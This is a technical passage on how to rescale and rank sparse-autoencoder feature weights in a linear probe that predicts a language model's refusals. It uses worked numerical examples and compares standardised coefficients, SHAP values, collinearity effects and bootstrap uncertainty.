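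Multiplying the weight by m, the feature's average activation over its firings, gives the average amount the feature adds to the probe's output when it is present, however rare it is. The result resembles the max-normalised coefficient but is more stable because it uses every firing instead of only the strongest. If activation strengths are exponentially distributed, the sampling error with 100 firings is about 10% for m and about 25% for the maximum. Unlike the maximum, m also doesn't tend to rise as the dataset grows.

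The last row shows how much each feature helps separate refusals from answers. The differences for all features add up to the gap between the probe's mean log-odds on refused and answered prompts. If the means are 3 and −5, the gap is 8, and explosives contributes 0.1 of that 8. Politeness drops below explosives in this row because it adds almost as much to the log-odds of answered prompts as to those of refused ones.

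A feature can have a positive value in this row even if it counts against refusal. Suppose a formatting feature has a weight of −1.5 and fires with a mean strength of 2 on 5% of refusals and 20% of answers. It lowers the log-odds by 0.15 on the average refusal and by 0.6 on the average answer, so it widens the gap between them by 0.45.

Another practical advantage of the difference between the classes is that it doesn't change with the proportion of refusals in the dataset, as long as the kinds of refused and answered prompts stay the same. A balanced training set and real traffic with 2% refusals would then give the same difference, but different averages over all prompts and different standard deviations.

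### Level importance

Statisticians have long used the first average in the table. In *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, Grömping (2007) calls the raw coefficient multiplied by the variable's mean "level importance" and cites Achen (1982) as advocating it. The level importances of all the variables, plus the constant, add up to the mean outcome. Grömping leaves the measure aside because her article is about explaining the outcome's variance, which is often what people want when they ask for "relative importance".

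Level importance depends on where a variable's zero lies, which can be arbitrary. Suppose electricity use rises by 0.9 units per degree Celsius, which is 0.5 units per degree Fahrenheit. At an average temperature of 20°C, or 68°F, the level importance of temperature is 18 in Celsius and 34 in Fahrenheit. The constant term changes to offset the difference, so the predictions are the same.

SAE features mostly avoid this problem because zero means that the feature is inactive. Level importance is therefore more meaningful for a sparse feature than for temperature. It is less meaningful for a feature that is almost always active, since prompts where it is zero hardly ever occur.

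### Subtracting the average activation

Dense features can make large contributions that vary little between prompts. Suppose a feature fires on every prompt with a mean strength of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and its weight is 0.5. It contributes about 5 to the log-odds each time, which could be the largest contribution for every prompt. But if you removed the feature and added 5 to b, the log-odds would typically change by only about 0.5.

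Centring the contribution fixes this. Instead of w·z, you calculate

w·(z − E[z])

On a prompt where the dense feature has an activation of 11, centring reduces its contribution from 5.5 to 0.5. The centred contributions add up to the difference between the prompt's log-odds and the mean log-odds, so they explain why this prompt scored higher or lower than average. Multiplying a standardised coefficient by a z-scored activation gives the same values because the standard deviations cancel, so contributions computed from a probe trained on z-scored features are already centred.

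A drawback of centring is that silent features also have contributions. When the politeness feature is silent, its centred contribution is −0.8, because the prompt lacks something that raises the log-odds of the average prompt. The explosives feature contributes only −0.002 when silent. But tens of thousands of features may be silent on any prompt, and their small contributions can add up. A practical compromise is to centre the dense features, leave the sparse ones uncentred and add the removed means to the constant.

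The centred contribution is also a feature's SHAP value in a linear model with independent features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP as a general way to divide a model's prediction among its inputs. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the gains from cooperation. You start from the model's average prediction and reveal the input's features one at a time. Each feature gets the resulting change in the expected prediction, averaged over every possible order of revealing them.

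For a linear model with independent features, the order makes no difference. Before you know feature j, its expected contribution is w·E[z], and afterwards it is w·z. Learning its value tells you nothing about the other features, so the change is w·(z − E[z]) at whatever point you reveal it. The proof in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) follows the same steps. Lundberg and Lee credit Štrumbelj and Kononenko with noting the result earlier. (Their formula for linear models gives b as the starting value, but the sum works only if you start from the mean log-odds, which is also what their general definition implies.)

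*Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) extends the analysis to models with several outputs and shows that Shapley's rules require dividing each output among the features separately. A probe that distinguishes several kinds of refusal would therefore need one set of contributions for each kind.

The result changes when features depend on each other. Suppose features A and B always fire together, with strength 1, on 10% of prompts, and the probe gives A a weight of 2 and B a weight of 0. On a prompt where they fire, the centred contributions are 1.8 for A and 0 for B. But if you reveal B first, you also learn that A is firing, so the expected log-odds rise by 1.8 before you reveal A. SHAP values based on conditional expectations average over the two orders, so each feature gets 0.9. These values include the information B gives about A, while the centred contributions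 still add up correctly and describe the probe's arithmetic, which doesn't use B. Since SAE features often fire together, a report should state which of the two measures it shows.

You can subtract a reference value other than the overall mean. Lundberg and Lee describe an older attribution method, DeepLIFT, in which the user chooses a reference value for each input. For a refusal probe, a sensible choice is the feature's average activation on answered prompts. The contributions then show how a prompt's log-odds differ from those of the average answered prompt. Averaging them over all refused prompts gives the difference between the classes in the last row of the table.

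Centred contributions average zero over the whole dataset, so a ranking has to use their size. If you square them, take the average and then the square root, you get |w|·σ, the size of the standardised coefficient. Another common summary is the average absolute value. If every firing is stronger than the feature's overall mean, this equals

2p(1 − p)·|w|·m

The average absolute SHAP value is zero for a feature that always fires with the same strength, as it should be. For a rare feature, it is almost exactly twice the uncentred average over all prompts. Centring therefore solves the problem of dense features, but ranking by this value still puts rare features near the bottom.

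### Rankings with and without activations

A study of image models shows how much including activations in the calculation can change a ranking. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) used a vision model that computes one vector for each small patch of an image and a summary vector for the whole image. They trained one SAE on the patch vectors and another on the summary vectors, using photographs of birds, and then looked for the patch features that affect a given summary feature.

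Each patch feature has a sensitivity, which measures how much the summary feature would change for a small increase in the patch feature's activation. It plays the same role as a probe weight, except that it comes from a gradient and can differ from patch to patch. To get an attribution score, Gu and colleagues multiply the sensitivity by the activation on each relevant patch and add up the absolute values. (In language models, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, similarly rank SAE features by gradient times activation.)

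For one summary feature, the patch feature with the second-highest attribution score ranked 146th by sensitivity. Its average sensitivity was 0.004, but its average activation was 239. The patch feature with the third-highest attribution score had twice the sensitivity and an average activation of 59. The eight features with the highest attribution scores ranked from 3rd to 203rd by sensitivity.

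These ranks come from a single summary feature, but Gu and colleagues' steering experiments show a similar pattern more broadly. When they chose 128 patch features by sensitivity alone, 96% were inactive in the relevant parts of the image. Pushing the patch vectors along these features' directions affected other summary features more than using features chosen by attribution score, and strong pushes stopped working sooner. With only a few features, choosing by sensitivity worked slightly better.

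In another test, steering the features with the highest attribution scores changed the summary feature by 7.7 on average, compared with 0.23 for random active features. Part of this difference arose because the test steered features with large activations more strongly. Relative to steering strength, the effect was still about ten times as large as for random features, which is good evidence that the scores identify influential features.

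Even so, the top of the list illustrates the problem with dense features. The same patch feature came first in all three of the summary features that Gu and colleagues break down in detail. It responds most strongly to the background and less strongly to the bird. In the example with reported ranks, it had an average activation of 340 and the third-highest sensitivity, so its activation doesn't fully explain its position, but subtracting its mean might have lowered its score considerably.

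Anthropic's circuit-tracing method, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025, applies a similar correction to connections between features inside a language model. A "virtual weight" is the direct effect of one unit of a source feature's activation on a target feature. Some large virtual weights connect features that never fire together, so they have no effect on real text. To filter these out, the method multiplies each virtual weight by the source's average activation, counting the source as zero whenever the target is inactive. A second version counts text more heavily when the target fires strongly on it, because weak activations often mix several meanings. For a feature that makes the model name a game, sorting connections by the second version removed many unrelated ones and kept sensible ones, such as one with a feature for Ultimate frisbee.

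For a refusal probe, the closest equivalent is the average contribution over refused prompts, which can inherit the method's weaknesses. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, many connections with extremely small virtual weights rise to the top of the new ranking, so the activation statistics do much more than remove spurious connections. The method also handles inhibition poorly. In a probe, a feature with a negative weight may prevent refusals, and the average over refused prompts leaves out the prompts where the feature succeeds. The formatting feature from the earlier example contributes an average of only −0.15 over refused prompts, but it widens the gap between the classes by 0.45.

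The academic-formatting feature in the bioweapons classifier of Bricken and colleagues also had a large negative weight. It fired on only 10–15% of examples in three synthetic datasets, so its average contribution over all examples there was about 10–15% of its average when it fired. When they set its activations to zero and retrained the classifier, performance fell on those three datasets but not on two other synthetic datasets or the "human" one. The feature therefore mattered for some datasets even though it didn't fire on most of their examples. However, retraining lets other features take over part of its role, so the loss in performance can't be calculated from its contribution in the original classifier.

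### Prompts that an average hides

A rare feature can change the prediction on individual prompts even if its average contribution is tiny. Suppose the explosives feature fires on ten of 10,000 prompts. Without it, the log-odds of refusal on each of those ten would be −1, and the feature adds 2. The probability of refusal rises from 27% to 73%, so the prediction changes from "answer" to "refuse" on all ten. The feature's average contribution over all 10,000 prompts is only 0.002.

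The politeness feature fires on 4,000 of the same prompts and also adds 2 on average. Suppose it raises the log-odds from −8 to −6 each time. The probability of refusal then rises from 0.03% to 0.25%, which changes no predictions. Its average contribution is still 400 times that of the explosives feature.

You can find cases like these by subtracting a feature's contribution from the log-odds of each prompt and counting how many predictions change. This takes little compute because you only need to check the prompts on which the feature fires. The counts for different features can overlap, so they can't simply be added together. In the two-feature probe, for example, removing either explosives or caution changes the same prediction.

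Politeness has so little effect here because the same contribution changes the probability much less when the log-odds are far from zero. Competition between possible outputs can have a similar effect in a language model. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) measures how much each virtual weight in a one-layer model changes the output probabilities. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" is to "utions", a continuation that never occurs in the training data. Its measured effect is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective weights from "IN", because contributions from other parts of the model outweigh it. Multiplying by the average activation wouldn't have lowered its rank among the weights from "IN", since they would all get the same factor.

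Across the whole tiny model, useful and harmful weights appear at every raw size. Removing the 70% of weights with the smallest measured effect increases the model's loss by only 0.01 nats (the unit for loss computed with natural logarithms). Raw size can still be informative. For one feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights point to sensible continuations and are among the most helpful.

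The same kind of measurement works for a refusal probe. For each prompt, you calculate the probability of refusal with and without a feature's contribution, then average the absolute change over all prompts. In the example, the explosives feature changes the probability by 46 percentage points on ten prompts, and the politeness feature changes it by 0.21 points on 4,000. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the effect of politeness is less than twice that of explosives, whereas on the log-odds scale it is 400 times as large.

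## One refusal probe ranked in five ways

The probe in this section and all its numbers are invented. It predicts refusal from four SAE features, using each feature's maximum activation over the prompt. The table gives each feature's firing frequency p, the mean m and standard deviation s of its activation when it fires, its maximum activation M and its raw weight w.

| Feature | p | m | s | M | w |
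|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, violent request | 0.20 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 0.5 |
| B, rare hazardous-substance term | 0.01 | 10 | 4 | 30 | 0.4 |
| C, near-constant chat-format feature | 0.95 | 4 | 0.5 | 6 | −0.6 |
| D, small-valued feature | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 3.0 |

A feature like C is realistic because taking the maximum over each prompt's tokens makes dense features nearly constant. If a feature has an independent 10% chance of firing on each token, the threshold Sun and colleagues use for dense features, it fires at least once in 96% of 30-token prompts.

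### Five measures, five orders

The standard deviation σ over all prompts comes from the earlier formula, σ² = p·s² + p(1 − p)·m².

| Feature | p·s² | p(1 − p)·m² | σ² | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.16 × 4 = 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.917 |
| B | 0.01 × 16 = 0.16 | 0.0099 × 100 = 0.99 | 1.15 | 1.072 |
| C | 0.95 × 0.25 = 0.2375 | 0.0475 × 16 = 0.76 | 0.9975 | 0.999 |
| D | 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001 | 0.09 × 0.04 = 0.0036 | 0.0046 | 0.068 |

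The next table multiplies the absolute value of each weight by the four scale factors.

| Measure | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weight | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.0 | D, C, A, B |
| Times σ | 0.5 × 0.917 = 0.46 | 0.4 × 1.072 = 0.43 | 0.6 × 0.999 = 0.60 | 3.0 × 0.068 = 0.20 | C, A, B, D |
| Times M | 0.5 × 8 = 4.0 | 0.4 × 30 = 12 | 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 | 3.0 × 0.8 = 2.4 | B, A, C, D |
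| Times m | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 0.4 × 10 = 4.0 | 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 | 3.0 × 0.2 = 0.6 | B, C, A, D |
| Times p·m | 0.20 × 1.0 = 0.20 | 0.01 × 4.0 = 0.04 | 0.95 × 2.4 = 2.28 | 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06 | C, A, D, B |

All five orders are different. D has by far the largest raw weight, but its activations are so small that it comes last on three of the other measures. B is first on two measures and last on two others. The orders for M and m differ only in that A and C swap places, because A's maximum is four times its typical activation, while C's is only one and a half times its own.

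Real data can produce the same kind of reversal. In scikit-learn's wage tutorial, union membership has the largest raw coefficient, at 0.117 in absolute value, while a year of experience has 0.035. Union membership is a yes-or-no variable with a standard deviation of about 0.4, and the standard deviation of experience is about 12 years. When each coefficient is multiplied by its variable's standard deviation, experience scores roughly ten times as high as union membership, and the three most influential variables are age, experience and education.

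### How much firing frequency counts

Much of the disagreement comes from how the measures depend on firing frequency, p. For rare features with the same weight and the same size when firing, w·m doesn't depend on p, w·σ grows with the square root of p, and w·p·m grows in proportion to p. The measure that uses the maximum, M, doesn't depend on p either, provided that M doesn't vary with the number of firings in the reference set.

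B fires a twentieth as often as A, but a typical firing adds four times as much to the log-odds. B's score is therefore 4 times A's on w·m, but 0.2 times A's (4/20) on w·p·m. It is about 0.89 times A's (4/√20) on w·σ. The exact w·σ ratio is 0.94, because A isn't really rare and B's firings vary a little less in proportion to their size.

You could also choose a power between these and rank features by |w|·m·pᵏ. B leads for k below about 0.46, and A leads above that. Scaling by the standard deviation falls very close to this crossover, so a small change in the data could reverse the order of A and B in the second row of the table. In a reference set of 1,000 prompts, you would expect B to fire 10 times. If it fired 12 times with the same m and s, its standardised coefficient would be 0.47, just ahead of A's 0.46. B would fire 12 or more times by chance in about 30% of such sets.

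Firing frequencies can differ this much within a single list of top features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) trains a sentiment classifier on 512 SAE features together with synthetic copies of them, and scores the real features against the copies. One high-scoring feature is active on 74% of inputs and another on 5.2%. If both were on/off features that added the same amount to the log-odds when they fired, they would tie on w·m, but the common one would score twice as high on w·σ and 14 times as high on w·p·m.

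*Pando* (2026), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests another way to weight frequency. It ranks SAE features by mean activation times ln(1/p), to favour features that are relevant in context but rare overall. This borrows from search engines, which give less weight to words that appear in almost every document. Multiplying the last row of the probe's table by ln(1/p) gives 0.32 for A, 0.18 for B, 0.12 for C and 0.14 for D, so C drops from first to last. The logarithm helps rare features much less. B is 20 times rarer than A, but its logarithm is only about three times as large, which makes up for little of the difference.

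### The constant part of C

C's 2.28 on the last measure is mostly a constant. Suppose the probe's intercept b is 0.4. With the signs restored, the average log-odds over all prompts are

0.4 + 0.20 + 0.04 − 2.28 + 0.06 = −1.58

If you removed C and lowered b by 2.28, to −1.88, the average would be the same. The predictions for most prompts would hardly change either. C's mean over all prompts is 0.95 × 4 = 3.8, so at its typical value of 4 it moves the log-odds from their average by only

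−0.6 × (4 − 3.8) = −0.12

*Explain Individual Predictions*, a textbook chapter, gives a similar example from a linear model of daily bicycle rentals. On a January day at 1.6°C, temperature contributes 177.6 rentals, more than the 124.9 for a working day. This implies a weight of about 111 rentals per degree, so temperature would contribute more than 2,200 at 20°C. The cold therefore greatly reduces the prediction compared with other days. To show this, the chapter plots each contribution against its distribution in the data. The same plot for C would show a tall cluster around −2.4 and a small one at zero.

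C matters in the small cluster, the 5% of prompts where it is silent. Its silence there raises the log-odds by 0.6 × 3.8 = 2.28 above their average. Switching between silence and firing accounts for 0.76 of C's variance of 0.9975, or 76%. If every prompt used the chat format, C's standard deviation would be 0.5 and its standardised coefficient 0.30, moving it from first place to third.

Inconsistent formatting of the prompts could easily create a feature like this. Bricken and colleagues found that the data for the language model, the SAE and the classifier had to be consistent in whether they marked speakers with "Human" and "Assistant" tags. Adding the tags to the classifier's data made their SAE features perform better. A refusal dataset that mixes tagged and untagged prompts could therefore give a chat-format feature a large standardised coefficient, especially if the untagged prompts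 come from a source with many harmful requests.

### Which measure answers which question

The political scientist Christopher Achen distinguished three kinds of importance, which Grömping (2015) explains in *Variable importance in regression models*. Level importance is the coefficient times the mean. Theoretical importance is the raw coefficient, if the variables have a natural scale. Dispersion importance is the standardised coefficient, which Achen thought was seldom of interest even though everyone used it. Grömping mentions a study that chose level importance because it was simple to compute, and objects that the choice should depend on the research question.

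Unit-length decoder vectors put SAE features on a common scale. D has the largest raw weight, so a one-unit increase in its activation would change the log-odds more than the same increase in any other feature. But D never exceeds 0.8 in the reference set, so one unit is more than its whole observed range. This per-unit effect is not what most readers of a refusal probe want to know.

One common question is what separates the prompts in this dataset, meaning why the probe's log-odds are high for some prompts and low for others. Standardised coefficients answer it, since for uncorrelated features their squares add up to the variance of the log-odds:

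0.21 + 0.18 + 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.79

C accounts for about 45% of this variance, A for 26%, B for 23% and D for 5%. Grömping is sceptical of standardised coefficients when the variables are correlated.

A feature can also matter because it can change the prediction on a single prompt. On an ordinary chat prompt where C has its typical value of 4 and the other features are inactive, the log-odds of refusal are 0.4 − 2.4 = −2.0, a 12% probability. A feature has to add more than 2 to the log-odds to change the prediction. The table shows the effect of one change at a time.

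| Change to the ordinary prompt | Log-odds | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A fires at 2 | −2.0 + 1.0 = −1.0 | 27% |
| B fires at 10 | −2.0 + 4.0 = 2.0 | 88% |
| C is silent | −2.0 + 2.4 = 0.4 | 60% |
| D fires at 0.2 | −2.0 + 0.6 = −1.4 | 20% |

Only B and C, the two features with the largest w·m, change the prediction. The result for C is worrying, since the probe predicts refusal for a harmless prompt just because the chat format is missing.

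At their maximum activations, A and D add 4.0 and 2.4, so either can also change the prediction. However, A does so only when its activation exceeds 4, which is two standard deviations above its mean when firing, and D only when its activation exceeds 0.67, which is nearly five standard deviations above its mean when firing. B does so above 5, which is half its typical activation. So w·m is usually the better guide to what a feature does when it fires, and w·M is useful for finding rare failures or planning an attack. Whether a feature fires can matter more than how strongly. Bricken and colleagues also trained decision trees on SAE features, and in the simple tree they show, the activation thresholds were all close to zero.

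A safety team may instead want to know what accounts for the average gap between refused and answered prompts. The five measures can't show this because they don't use the labels. Suppose the model refuses 20% of prompts, and each feature has the same m on refused and answered prompts. The firing frequencies below are consistent with the overall values of p.

| Feature | p, refused | p, answered | w·m times the difference |
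|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 1.0 × 0.50 = 0.50 |
| B | 5% | 0% | 4.0 × 0.05 = 0.20 |
| C | 83% | 98% | −2.4 × −0.15 = 0.36 |
| D | 42% | 2% | 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.24 |

The average log-odds are 1.30 higher on refused prompts, and the order is A, C, D, B, which differs from all five earlier rankings. C's contribution has fallen from 2.28 to 0.36 because most of the 2.28 was the same in both classes. B fires only on refusals, but it ranks last because it doesn't fire on 95% of them.

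D's weight is probably too small. The model refuses 84% of the prompts on which D fires (0.084 of 0.10), compared with 60% for A (0.12 of 0.20). Yet a typical firing of D adds only 0.6 to the log-odds, while a typical firing of A adds 1.0. Shrinkage from fitting the probe with a penalty on its weights and unscaled activations could explain this.

A feature selection step before the probe might have excluded D. The difference between D's mean activations in the two classes is 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08, compared with 1.0 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.6 for C, so a minimum difference of 0.1 would exclude it. The firing-rate difference that Joad and colleagues use would put D second, at 0.40, behind A at 0.50.

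*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) acknowledges that its SAE probes, which select features by mean difference, may miss small-valued features like D, and suggests normalising by each feature's mean activation. In the example, this gives 5 for B, 4 for D, 2.5 for A and 0.16 for C, so D is now included. But any feature that fires only on refusals scores 5, even if it fires on a single prompt, so the measure should also require a minimum number of firings.

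### What to report with the weights

If a report lists w, p, m, s and M for each feature, a reader can rebuild all five rankings. The mean and standard deviation over all prompts aren't enough. Grömping lists a common requirement that a measure of importance should depend only on the variables' means, variances and covariances, but w·m and w·M don't meet it, because neither m nor M follows from those statistics. At a minimum, a report on a probe should state:

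- the raw weight w of each feature, with its sign and how the labels are coded
- the firing frequency p and the mean activation when firing, m
- the scale factor behind any rescaled coefficient, as a number for each feature
- the reference set used to compute p, m and the scale factor
- the pooling rule
- the type and strength of the penalty
- whether scaling came before or after fitting.

The unit of the output also matters. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* fits a ridge regression to the log-probability of refusal, using 75 SAE features. Its weights are changes in log-probability, so they aren't directly comparable with the weights of a logistic probe, which are changes in log-odds. The two units are almost the same when refusal is unlikely. When refusal is nearly certain, the log-probability barely moves because it can't exceed zero, while the log-odds can keep rising.

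One study may scale features in several ways, so naming the scale factor and reference set for each step avoids confusion. *ESSI* divides each feature by its maximum before training the probe that selects features. To remove a concept from an image, it scales the edit by each feature's mean activation over images of that concept. To insert a concept, it uses the mean over the SAE's training data. Each choice suits its purpose, but calling any of them "normalised activation" would be ambiguous.

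Saving the scale factors with the probe is as important as stating them. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a good procedure for probes on ordinary activation vectors. The researchers computed the means and standard deviations on the training data alone and saved them with each probe. They used the same values when they tested the probe on other datasets and when they extracted its coefficients to steer the model. Recomputing the standard deviations on each new dataset would have changed what the weights meant.

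The strength of the penalty can change even a coefficient's sign. In the scikit-learn tutorial, the coefficient for age is negative with almost no penalty and positive with a ridge penalty chosen by cross-validation, although the two models predict wages about equally well. Age and experience are strongly correlated, and the penalty spreads the weight between them. The tutorial also recommends refitting the model on different parts of the data to see how much each coefficient varies. Adding that variation to the list would be useful for any feature that fires on only a few prompts.

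It also helps to report more than one ranking. *Interpreting Multiple Linear Regression*, by Nathans, Oswald and Nimon, criticises social scientists for relying too heavily on standardised coefficients and recommends using several measures together. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) ranks candidate SAE reasoning features by Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' means divided by their standard deviation, then repeats the analysis with two other rankings. One is ROC-AUC, the probability that a random example from one group has a higher activation than a random example from the other. ROC-AUC doesn't depend on the activation's unit. For Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, 95 of the top 100 features by ROC-AUC respond mainly to particular tokens, and the other five also turn out not to be genuine reasoning features. The results with Cohen's d are very similar,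 but this agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems because the ROC-AUC list includes only features with a Cohen's d of at least 0.3.

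## What rescaled coefficients still cannot show

Scaling gives features a common unit, but a feature's weight also depends on which other features are in the probe. When two features fire together, it may be impossible to tell from the training data which one should get the weight, and the split then depends on the regularization penalty.

### Features that fire together

Suppose feature B is an exact copy of feature A at twice the size, so B's activation is 2z whenever A's is z. Suppose also that the best fit adds 1 to the log-odds of refusal for each unit of A's activation. Every pair of weights with

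w_A + 2w_B = 1

makes the same predictions. Under an L1 penalty, producing the whole effect through A costs twice as much as producing it through B, so the lasso gives all the weight to B. Under an L2 penalty, the cheapest pair is 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B. B has twice the weight and twice the activation, so it contributes four times as much as A.

Dividing each feature by its standard deviation or its maximum makes the two inputs identical. Ridge then splits the effect evenly between them. The lasso has no unique answer, because every split without a negative weight has the same penalty, so the result depends on the fitting software, for example on which feature it updates first. The table gives the weights converted back to raw units and leaves out the small amount by which a penalty shrinks the total.

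| Penalty and scaling | Raw weight on A | Raw weight on B | Share of the effect, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso, unscaled | 0 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Ridge, unscaled | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 to 4 |
| Ridge, scaled | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 to 1 |
| Lasso, scaled | between 0 and 1 | between 0 and 0.5 | any |

Splitting weight evenly among duplicated features pushes them down a ranking. If ten copies share a total effect of 2, each gets 0.2 and ranks below a lone feature with an effect of 0.5. The lasso may instead give one copy the full 2 and the other nine nothing, and a reader could wrongly conclude that those nine are unrelated to refusal. It is safer to report the total contribution of each group of features that usually fire together, because that total barely depends on how the penalty divided the weight.

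Exact copies are probably uncommon in an SAE, but features often share a concept without being copies. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studies two ways this happens. In feature splitting, a single feature of a small SAE becomes several more specific features in a larger one. In feature absorption, a general feature does not fire on some inputs that fit its description, because a more specific feature fires there and includes the general feature's direction in its own.

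One SAE for Gemma-2-2B has separate features for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". The probe doesn't divide weight between split features like these, because they fire on different tokens, but splitting still changes the scaled coefficients. Suppose an explosives feature that fires on 2% of prompts splits into two features that fire on 1% each, each with the original weight and strength. The effect of a typical firing, w·m, stays the same, but each new feature's standardised coefficient is about 71% of the original, and its average contribution over all prompts is half the original. Using a larger dictionary can therefore lower a concept's rank.

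Absorption is harder to notice. In another SAE for the same model, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that fires on most tokens starting with "S" but not on "short", where a feature for that word fires instead. The "short" feature's direction is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's is, but its activation is about five times as large, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. In a refusal probe, an explosives feature might not fire on prompts that name one particular compound. The compound's own feature would then need a weight that accounts for explosives in general as well as the compound, and the explosives feature's weight would understate how much the probe relies on the topic. Retraining the SAE could divide the topic among features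 differently, since many features don't recur across training runs.

### Weights that cancel noise

A feature can also have a large weight without being related to refusal. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain how this happens with brain recordings. Suppose one sensor measures the signal of interest plus interference from the heartbeat, and a second measures only that interference. Subtracting the second measurement from the first recovers the signal, so the best classifier gives the sensors weights of 1 and −1, even though the second sensor measures none of the signal.

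The same could happen with SAE features. A "violent request" feature might respond both to requests for violence and to violent vocabulary, while a second feature responds only to the vocabulary. If violent vocabulary is equally common in refused and answered prompts, the second feature doesn't predict refusal on its own. The probe still needs to give it a negative weight to cancel the effect of vocabulary on the first feature. Someone reading the weights might wrongly conclude that violent vocabulary makes the model more willing to answer.

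In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the useless channel gets twice the weight of the useful one. The useful channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the label and the useless one 0.04, but the best combination of the two reaches 0.92. The variances they give imply standard deviations of about 1.81 for the useful channel and 0.39 for the useless one, so the standardised coefficients are in a ratio of 1.81 to 0.77. Rescaling therefore ranks the useful channel first, but the useless channel's coefficient is still 43% as large.

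Of the measures described earlier, only the difference in average contribution between refused and answered prompts would expose a feature like the one for violent vocabulary. Violent vocabulary is equally common in both groups, so the feature's difference is zero. The probe would still be less accurate without the feature, so a zero difference doesn't mean the feature is unnecessary.

Haufe and colleagues recommend converting the weights into an "activation pattern". For a probe with one output, each feature's value in the pattern is its covariance with the probe's log-odds, divided by the variance of the log-odds. In the second example, this gives the useless channel exactly zero. They also simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels, where they knew which channels contained the signal. The patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true layout of the signal. The weights had correlations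 of 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with L1 and 0.76 with L2, so penalties helped, but the weights still matched the signal less closely than the patterns did.

Multiplying a feature's activations by ten makes its pattern value ten times larger, so a ranking of SAE features by pattern still depends on their scale. A pattern also includes features with zero weight that fire alongside the ones the probe uses. It shows where the signal appears in the data, while the weights show how the probe calculates its output.

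### Rare features and refitting

A feature that fires on 1% of prompts fires about 20 times in a training set of 2,000. Suppose the model refuses 15 of those 20 prompts and half of the other 1,980. If the feature is on/off and the probe has no other features and no penalty, its weight is ln 3, or about 1.10, with a standard error of

√(1/15 + 1/5 + 1/990 + 1/990) ≈ 0.52

The weight's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.08 to 2.11, so the odds of refusal might be anywhere from about 1.1 to 8 times higher when the feature fires. A feature that fires on 800 of the 2,000 prompts, with the same share of refusals, has the same weight but a standard error of only 0.10.

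Rescaling does not make the rare feature's weight more precise. Z-scoring multiplies the weight and its standard error by the same σ, so the weight is still 2.1 standard errors from zero. Dividing by the maximum M may add uncertainty, because 20 firings also give a poor estimate of M. A penalty can make the weight vary less between samples, but it does so partly by keeping the weight close to zero in all of them.

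This uncertainty also affects rankings. Suppose a common feature has a weight of 0.80 with a standard error of 0.10, so it ranks below the rare feature, whose weight is 1.10. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the common feature would rank higher in about 29% of new training sets of the same size.

You can estimate the uncertainty without new data by refitting the probe on resampled data, a method called the bootstrap. You draw 2,000 prompts at random, with replacement, from the 2,000 in the training set, so some appear several times and others not at all. You then repeat the whole procedure on the new sample, including any feature selection, scaling and choice of penalty, and rank the features again. After a few hundred repetitions, you can report each feature's median rank and the range that covers 90% of its ranks. A median rank alone, like the one Feldman and colleagues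 use, doesn't show how much the ranks vary.

If the dataset contains several paraphrases of the same request, it is better to draw whole groups of paraphrases, because drawing near-copies separately would make the ranks look too stable. Some samples will also contain no firings of a very rare feature: about 37% of them if the feature fires once in the dataset, and 5% if it fires three times. Leaving those samples out would make the feature look more reliable than it is, so it should get the lowest rank in them.

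A wide range of ranks doesn't always mean that a feature is rare. Under a lasso, either of two near-duplicate features may rank first depending on the resample, so both ranks vary even though the features' combined contribution is stable. A narrow range doesn't prove that a feature is related to refusal either. In the simulations by Haufe and colleagues, the large weights on channels without signal were highly stable across repetitions. An accidental correlation in the training set, like the one behind the formatting feature in Bricken and colleagues' bioweapons classifier, will also persist across resamples, because they are drawn from the same data.

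### From the probe to the language model

The weights describe only how features affect the probe's output, so you can't learn from them whether the language model would answer a request about explosives if you removed the explosives feature from its activation vector. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) measured how much a feature's effect on the probe can differ from its effect on the language model.

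The study used GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a public SAE at one layer. Its eleven tasks cover factual recall, word tasks such as antonyms, tasks whose pattern is given in the prompt, and arithmetic. The outcome is the log-probability of the correct answer, measured in standard deviations within each task. The study compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, because otherwise a probe would mostly learn differences between answers and lengths.

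Their probe is simpler than a refusal probe. It fits a least-squares line for one feature at a time. The input is the component of the last token's activation vector along the feature's decoder direction. The "probe-implied change" in the outcome is the slope multiplied by the average change that an intervention makes to the input.

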